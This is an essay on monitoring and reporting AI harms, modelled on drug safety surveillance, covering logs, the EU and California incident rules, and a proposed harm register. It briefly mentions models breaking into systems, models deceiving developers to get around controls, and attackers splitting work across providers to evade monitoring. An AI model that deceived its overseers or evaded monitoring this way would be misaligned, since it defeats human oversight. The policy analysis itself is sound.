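A drug company doesn't know who takes its pills, when, or with what. The operator of a hosted model can log every request and answer, along with the model version that produced it. It can therefore count uses directly, while the FDA has to reconstruct that count for drugs from insurance records. The operator can also act on what it finds. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it identified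 them and warned the affected organisations.

Developers can also use logs to adapt a test that doctors use to check whether a drug caused a symptom. If a rash clears when a patient stops a drug and returns when they restart it, the drug probably caused it. Similarly, a developer can rerun a troubling conversation hundreds of times on the same version of the model and count how often the bad answer comes back. The count measures the model's behavior, but not whether the answer led to anyone being hurt.

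Developers also cannot see all the ways hosted models are used. Under some business contracts, the developer keeps no record of the customer's conversations. Amazon sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service without passing customers' prompts on to the developers. An attacker can also divide the work among several companies' models so that no single operator sees enough to be concerned.

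The developer of an open-weight model gets a download count and very little else. A business that runs the model can keep its own logs, but neither the developer nor a regulator will see them unless a law requires it. People who run the model at home may keep no logs.

### Harm outside the conversation

A 16-year-old Californian died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death. The company's logs could show what he and the chatbot wrote but not that he had died, so his parents had to connect the two.

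Doctors routinely ask patients which medicines they take, but few ask about chatbots. A search of health records like Sentinel's would therefore find the injuries but miss the AI use. The developer has logs of that use, but they don't record injuries. Researchers could link the two sets of records for people who agreed to it. For everyone else, a regulator would have to rely on families, coroners and lawyers to notice a connection, which is roughly how drug monitoring worked before databases.

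Some people harmed by a model never use it. The AI Now Institute points out that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who have less power than they do. If a model wrongly rejects someone's loan application, that person may not know a model was involved, so they can't report the error.

### Current duties to report AI incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns that into deadlines for developers who sign it. California's SB 53 has its own list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

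| Event | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is part of a catastrophe |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, if tampering with or theft of the weights leads to death or injury |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from stolen or altered weights, loss of control or a catastrophe |
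| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, for bodily injuries with the same causes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Not listed separately | 15 days, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and no test was meant to provoke it |

California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. European signatories must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks. New York will require reports within 72 hours when its law takes effect in January.

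The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice and they die. A European signatory must report the death if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. California's SB 53 wouldn't require a report, because the death was neither a catastrophe nor a result of stolen weights or loss of control. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents' conduct met the rather demanding test for deception. It isn't clear that the European duty covers a research model the developer never meant to sell.

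The reporting deadlines also start running only when a developer learns of an incident. A 15-day deadline would not have shortened the three months Anthropic took to notice the earliest of its models' break-ins.

There is little public evidence yet of how well these duties work. California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027, and the AI Act doesn't require the European Commission to publish the reports it receives.

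### What happened with self-driving cars

Crash reporting for self-driving cars is a better-tested example of reporting harm from AI, because American companies have had to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration since 2021. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to the agency. It later paid $2 million in federal penalties, which it would be very unlikely to have faced if reporting had been voluntary.

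But the data are hard to interpret. The agency warns that the data don't show how far each company's cars have driven, and that companies whose cars send back more information will learn about more crashes. Tesla has marked its crash descriptions as confidential, so the public can see that a crash happened but not much about how it happened.

AI reports would be skewed in the same direction. The developer that monitors its model most closely would report the most incidents, and one that released open weights and did no further monitoring might report none. If the public or the regulator ranked companies by their number of reports, the ranking would favor companies that didn't monitor their models.

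### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. A regulator that collected these conversations would hold an unusually detailed record of their private lives, which other parts of government, including courts, would want to see. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted. Removing names would not be enough to protect people. In 2006 AOL published search histories with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one of the users within days.

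This is a strong objection to sending the government conversations, but a weak one to sending it only counts. Sentinel shows how to get counts without collecting the records. A regulator could write a query, such as how often a model gave dosing instructions for a dangerous drug. The developer would run it on its own logs and return the totals. Outside auditors could check a small sample on the developer's premises to verify the totals.

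Anthropic published a related method, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises conversations and sorts them into topics, and the system drops any topic so small that it might identify someone. This protects users' privacy, but it can discard the rare, serious cases a regulator most needs to see. Finding those cases would require a separate search under stricter rules.

Developers also worry that usage figures would help their competitors and that details of failures would help attackers. The AI Now Institute suggests looking for a balance between publishing enough for outsiders to check a company's results and publishing everything the company submits. Neither concern is a good reason to withhold information from the regulator, which could see exact figures and publish rates in broad ranges. It could also hold back the details of a jailbreak until the developer had fixed it.

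Fear of lawsuits may discourage reporting more than either. The FDA says a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and an AI law could include a similar statement.

### What a register of AI harms would need

Carpenter and Ezell note that a US government advisory committee called for an AI adverse-event system in 2023, with the FDA's system as a reference point. Volunteers already run an AI Incident Database, which depends heavily on news stories. Like the FDA's reports, it is useful for learning what can go wrong but can't be used to work out how often.

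Each report should identify the exact version of the model, including its system prompt, filters and tools, since any of these might have caused the problem. The register would also need to record how much people use each version, so that a regulator can compare rates. Suppose one version of a model drew 40 reports of dangerous medical advice from 20 million medical conversations, and the next drew 45 from 10 million. The rate rose from 2 per million to 4.5, though the number of reports barely changed. For hosted models, the developer can supply the number of conversations. For open-weight models, a regulator could estimate it from surveys and from the businesses that run them, and should publish the uncertainty.

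The companies would have to use the same definition of harm. Drug regulators use a standard medical dictionary, so that one doctor's "heart attack" and another's "myocardial infarction" are counted as the same event. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a common format for AI incident reports in 2025, but the European and Californian rules still define "incident" differently. A shared list should include near misses as well as injuries, because companies need to learn about possible catastrophes before anyone is hurt.

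Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the reports. With RotaShield, health officials could recommend a halt to vaccination. California's emergency office can receive an alarming report about a model, but SB 53 gives it no power to suspend the model. The European Commission can restrict a model or demand more information. A regulator with both powers could respond to a weak signal by ordering a study with a short deadline, and limit the model's use if the developer missed the deadline.
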